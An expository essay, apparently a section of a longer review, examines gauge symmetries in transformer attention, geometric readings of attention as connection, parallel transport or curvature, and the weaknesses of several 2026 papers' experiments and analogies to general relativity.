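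*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) proves a similar result for the GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen families. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full column rank and that inputs can control each head's attention. In a model with 110 million parameters, the symmetries account for more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions. This agrees with a direct count for 12 layers of 12 heads with d_k = 64. A and B have 4,096 entries each, which gives 12 × 12 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648 dimensions.

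These are only the redundancies of attention. GPT-2 also computes the same function if one doubles an entry of a normalization layer's learned scale and the matching entry of its offset, then halves the weights that multiply that entry of the layer's output.

Wang and Wang tested the symmetries on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, and invalid ones caused large errors. The first result follows from the algebra, so it mainly checks the code. The second only weakly supports the claim that no other symmetries exist. A few failed transformations cannot rule out all the others, so that claim depends on the proof.

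### The bundle of weight settings

In Wang and Wang's bundle, the fiber through a weight setting consists of all the settings that the symmetries can map it to, and the base is the set of functionally distinct models. The fibers are copies of the symmetry group, not vector spaces. In the one-number example, the fiber over the product 15 is the hyperbola of all pairs of weights whose product is 15.

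The construction works only for a generic set of weights. In the example, the pairs (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5) all have the product 0 and so compute the same function, but no A turns one into another. The pairs that compute this function therefore do not form a single copy of the group.

A connection has to specify which change of weights corresponds to a small change of the model. Wang and Wang choose the change orthogonal to the fiber, using ordinary distance between weight settings. This is the smallest change of weights that produces the given change of the model. At (3, 5) the fiber runs in the direction (3, −5), so the chosen direction is (5, 3). The Fisher–Rao metric, which measures a change of weights by its effect on the output probabilities, can't be used to make this choice because it assigns zero length to every step along a fiber. The pullback metric likewise assigns zero length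 to steps between merged inputs.

The direction (5, 3) is also the gradient of the product of the two weights. The loss is constant along each fiber, so its gradient is always orthogonal to the fiber. Plain gradient descent with very small steps therefore follows the connection exactly. Weight decay usually departs from the connection by pulling the weights partly along the fiber. The Adam optimizer also departs from it, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately.

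Wang and Wang show that the connection has nonzero curvature in general, so following a loop of models can lead back to the same function with different weights. But the query–key part has no curvature when d_k = 1. In that case, moving orthogonally to the fiber preserves the difference between the squared lengths of W_Q and W_K, and this difference and their product together determine the weights up to sign.

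An example with d_k = 2, not taken from the paper, repeats the walk on the sphere. Suppose tokens have three entries, and W_Q and W_K both equal a matrix whose columns are two perpendicular unit vectors. The score of two tokens is then their inner product after removing the parts along n, the direction perpendicular to both columns. Now suppose n moves from the north pole around the boundary of one eighth of the sphere. If the weights change as little as possible along the way, the two columns follow the projection rule, as the walker's arrow did. When n returns to the pole, every score is back to its original value, but the columns have turned by 90 degrees within their plane.

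Training does not complete such a loop, because gradient descent with small steps keeps lowering the loss, so it cannot return to an earlier model. Curvature could matter when two runs start from the same weights and reach the same model by different routes. The final weights could then differ by some A, which would complicate averaging them but would not affect the models' outputs. Wang and Wang propose an estimator for the holonomy of small loops and report that their checks agree with the theory. The area law would be a demanding test of this estimator.

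### Rotary position encoding

Many language models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, to make attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. RoPE divides the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score then contains W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where R consists of the rotations for the distance between the tokens. The change by A turns this product into W_Q A R A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, which equals the original for all distances only if A commutes with every R.

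Since the pairs rotate at different rates, A can't mix them. Within a pair, only rotations and uniform scaling commute with all rotations, so each pair allows two free parameters. The d_k/2 pairs therefore give A d_k free parameters, compared with d_k² without RoPE. For d_k = 64, that is 64 per head instead of 4,096. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so the value side keeps all its free parameters.

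### Which representations the symmetry affects

Multiplying a trained head's queries by an invertible matrix A and its keys by the inverse transpose of A leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular. If A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), they become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. The function therefore doesn't determine the lengths of queries, the angles between them or the meaning of single query entries. CKA scores of queries can also change if A stretches them more in some directions than in others.

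The symmetry does not change the scores, the attention weights or the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. It therefore has no effect on sparse-autoencoder features of the residual stream, the weekday ring, or the loops that Richards and Javidnia measured. It also does not affect how heads line up two character-count curves, because they do so through W_Q W_Kᵀ, which A does not change.

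A head applies the same matrix A to all tokens, so the symmetry does not allow each token to have its own axes. If token i used A_i and token j used A_j, the score would contain A_i A_j⁻¹ and would generally change. To keep the score the same, the network would need a map from one token's axes to the other's, which a connection between tokens would provide.

### What attention does to a vector

A head adds the following vector to token i:

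y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j M, with M = W_V W_O.

The attention weights α_ij, which come from the scores, are positive and sum to 1. Di Sipio and colleagues interpret α_ij W_V as a discrete connection and the sum as parallel transport of the value vectors. Unlike parallel transport, however, attention in general does not carry a single vector along a path, has no inverse, and is not linear, so doubling its input vectors need not double its output.

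**Averaging over sources.** A broader definition absorbs this easily, because one can transport each vector separately and average afterward, as graph networks with a built-in connection do. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian*, define a "connection walk" by

y_i = Σ_j α_ij x_j O_ij,

where O_ij is the transport from j to i. A single head is the case in which O_ij = M for every pair of tokens. Several heads together also form one such walk, up to a constant factor. Its weights are the average attention, and its transport is the average of the heads' matrices M_h, weighted by how much each head attends from i to j.

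In this version, transport can depend on the route. Suppose one head leaves vectors in the plane unchanged and another rotates them by 90 degrees. Where both heads attend equally, their average rotates vectors by 45 degrees and shrinks them to 71 percent of their length. Two routes that use the heads in different proportions can therefore give different results.

**Maps without an inverse.** M passes through a head's value vectors, which have d_v entries, so its rank is at most d_v. In the smallest GPT-2, d_v is 64 and the model's vectors have 768 entries, so each head discards at least 704 dimensions of its input. Lin and colleagues allow such maps, but the product of the maps around a loop may then have no inverse either, and the map back along an edge need not undo the map forward. In the example with two heads, if both attend equally in each direction, a round trip between two tokens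 rotates a vector by 90 degrees and halves its length.

Lin and colleagues show that a connection walk becomes an ordinary connection Laplacian, the operator that measures how far vectors disagree after transport, under two conditions. First, the walk must be reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from i to j as often as from j to i. Second, the transports must preserve lengths, and the transport from j to i must invert the one from i to j. In a language model where tokens cannot attend to later tokens, the walk cannot be reversible in any useful way, because it drifts toward the first token and never returns.

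They also report that in trained models from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, the transports are approximately scaled isometries, which stretch all directions equally, and that this tendency grows with model size. This finding does not follow from rewriting attention as a walk, which is exact by construction. Where one head dominates, M has low rank, so the isometry can hold only within a subspace. A more specific test would be to take pairs of tokens in a bidirectional model such as BERT and multiply the transport from one token to the other by the transport back. If the transports come from a connection, the product should be a multiple of the identity, which the attention formula alone does not imply.

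**The attention weight α_ij depends on the vector x_j**, so a token's contribution is not linear in its vector. Suppose a token has value x and score x, and competes with one token whose value and score are both 0. It contributes 0.73 when x = 1 and 1.76, more than twice as much, when x = 2. Attention can be treated as linear transport only by fixing the input, computing the weights and then holding them constant. Each text then has its own connection, as each input graph does in a sheaf network, and changing the vectors changes the connection. Chang and Chang instead propose using the Jacobian of attention, which is linear but describes only small changes.

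### A shared set of axes

A definition broad enough to include attention does not show that attention needs a connection. In *Relational Composition as Parallel Transport*, Sarkar, Mukherjee and Sato (2026) suppose that every token, or every entity in a story, has its own axes. They prove that a score can then depend on two vectors only through their lengths and the inner product of one with the other after transport. Standard attention is the special case in which all tokens share one set of axes, which they call the "flat sector". They add that sharing axes does not limit what a deep transformer can compute.

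Their view is compatible with Lin and colleagues' if attention is read like a gauge-equivariant convolution, with the flat rule as its transport and M as its kernel matrix. M may rotate or discard parts of a vector, but it does so after the axes are compared, and it would do the same to a vector from the token itself. On this reading, ordinary matrix multiplication explains everything the connection was supposed to explain.

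Sarkar and colleagues also prove that if a network has only one vector for each entity, any transport computed from two entities' vectors has rank at most one, so it can't be a rotation in two or more dimensions. This is because nothing besides the vector marks a direction in that entity's axes. A full transport therefore needs other information, for example the relation between the entities.

This theory predicts different results from a plain account. On a relational task, Sarkar and colleagues gave every entity's input its own random rotation. An ordinary bilinear score reached an accuracy of 0.19 (chance is 0.17), while a score with the correct transport reached 1.000 on three random seeds. The task has separate axes by design, so the result shows that transport can help on such a task, but not that language requires it.

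Their results on CLUTRR, a benchmark of family relationships, suggest that invertibility can even hurt performance. The networks trained on chains of two or three relations and were tested on chains of four to ten. A network with transports beat a comparable transformer by 41 percentage points, but it did worse than the transformer when the transports had to preserve lengths. Under the benchmark's rules, a sibling of a sibling is a sibling, so the map T for this relation must satisfy T² = T. The only invertible map that does is the identity.

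### The comparison with general relativity

Besides calling attention a connection, Di Sipio and colleagues treat the query–key scores as a metric on the space of representations, the layers as steps in time, and a token's path through the layers as an approximate geodesic, the straightest possible path in a curved space. They acknowledge that the scores aren't strictly a metric, because s_ij generally differs from s_ji and a token's score with itself can be negative.

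The construction also defines the connection in two ways that can't agree in general. In the main text, the connection consists of α_ij, W_V and W_O. In the appendix, it is derived from the metric and contains only W_Q and W_K, so changing W_V has no effect on it. Another problem is that the equation for a token's path is linear in the token's velocity, whereas the geodesic equation is quadratic. The quadratic form ensures that doubling the initial speed leaves the path unchanged, but with the linear form the path can depend on the speed.

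To test the theory, they measured how a token's path bends between layers in BERT and similar models. They counted an angle between successive steps as flat if it was below 80 degrees and as sharp if it was above 100. They also divided the length of the whole path by the straight distance from start to end. As a baseline, they generated 1,000 paths for each word with the same step lengths but random directions. The table shows some of the results for words from 100 sentences:

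| Model | Angles | Flat | Sharp | Length ratio | Length ratio, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | 500 | 193 | 0 | 3.73 | 2.28 |
| BERT base | 1,100 | 25 | 20 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| DeBERTa base | 1,100 | 21 | 236 | 2.71 | 2.63 |
| BERT large | 2,300 | 527 | 106 | 10.07 | 4.72 |
| RoBERTa large | 2,300 | 563 | 23 | 5.05 | 4.62 |

The random paths had almost no flat or sharp angles because random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular. Nearly any regularity in the updates will therefore beat this baseline. The statistical test adds flat and sharp angles together, so a perfectly straight path would get the highest possible score for curvature.

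The length ratio distinguishes straight paths from winding ones, but the normalization layers could explain the high values. After every block, BERT rescales the token's vector, which keeps its length roughly constant. Random steps between vectors of constant length tend to turn back slightly. If neighboring layers have a cosine of 0.825, 12 such steps give a length ratio of about 5.29, the same as for BERT base, and successive steps differ in direction by about 95 degrees. This calculation, which is not from the paper, shows that the ratio alone is not evidence of learned curvature, though it doesn't show that BERT's steps are random. An untrained network would be a better baseline. Aubry and colleagues used one for other language models and found that training made the paths straighter.

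The paper states that all p-values are below 0.005, but its table gives p = 1.00 for a small version of DeBERTaV3, whose length ratio was below that of the random paths. Even without these problems, bends in a single token's path would not be evidence of a curved space.

Another experiment is modeled on the measurement of starlight deflected by the sun during the 1919 solar eclipse. Di Sipio and colleagues wrote 50 sets of three sentences, such as "They went to the river bank yesterday", the same sentence without "river", and the same sentence without the control word "yesterday". They compared the paths of the word "bank" across the three sentences. In BERT base, removing "river" moved the final vector by a cosine distance of 0.20, while removing the control word moved it by 0.07. The mismatch in how the paths bend was 0.32 when "river" was removed and 0.10 when the control word was removed.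 The ordering was the same in the other models whose averages they report.

A plain account of attention predicts this too. Unlike "yesterday", "river" changes the meaning of "bank", so a model that mixes in information from the context should change the vector more in response to "river". Removing "river" also moves "bank" one position earlier, and BERT adds a different vector for each position. Replacing "river" with a word such as "old" would keep "bank" in the same position.

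The eclipse was a strong test because general relativity predicted a specific deflection, about 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge, twice the Newtonian value. Di Sipio and colleagues predict only that the path will bend. To go beyond the plain account, they would have to calculate the deflection from the metric and compare it with the measured one.

### Attention as curvature

Vasii (2026), in *Yang-Mills-Higgs Classification*, relates attention to curvature instead of transport. The paper concerns binary classification on spaces such as circles, spheres and the torus. Its classifier φ assigns to each point an element of the fiber there. It minimizes the energy

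∫‖D_A φ‖² + ∫‖F_A‖²,

while matching the known labels. D_A φ measures how much φ changes relative to the connection A, and F_A is the curvature of A. Physicists use the same kind of energy for force fields that interact with matter.

Curvature takes two directions and changes sign when they are swapped, F(u, v) = −F(v, u). Vasii therefore matches it only to the antisymmetric part of the query–key product. Let W_Q W_Kᵀ have rows (2, 3) and (1, 2), and let the tokens be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their scores for each other are 3 and 1, and each token's score with itself is 2. The antisymmetric part keeps only half the difference between 3 and 1, which is 1. It drops the average of those two scores and both self-scores, although attention uses all of them. A head with W_Q = W_K would have no curvature but could still attend strongly to some tokens and ignore others.

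Vasii states that this match is a definition, not a result derived from attention, and does not claim that trained transformers compute such connections. Attention weights depend on the tokens, but the connection in the worked cases is either flat or fixed by the topology of the bundle, so its curvature does not depend on the data.

The numerical experiment classifies points on a torus in an XOR pattern, where diagonally opposite regions share a label, and doesn't involve a transformer. Of four flat bundles, the one that twists like a Möbius strip in both directions had the lowest energy. An ordinary feed-forward network trained on the same points learned a different boundary, which did not reflect how the edges of the square join to form the torus. Because all four bundles are flat, the comparison tests the role of topology but cannot test the link between curvature and attention.

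One could test that link in a trained transformer by removing the antisymmetric part of W_Q W_Kᵀ in some heads and the symmetric part in others, keeping the changes equal in size. If attention works through curvature, removing the antisymmetric part should do more damage. This prediction does not yet follow from Vasii's theory. Models with RoPE would need a separate test for each distance between tokens.
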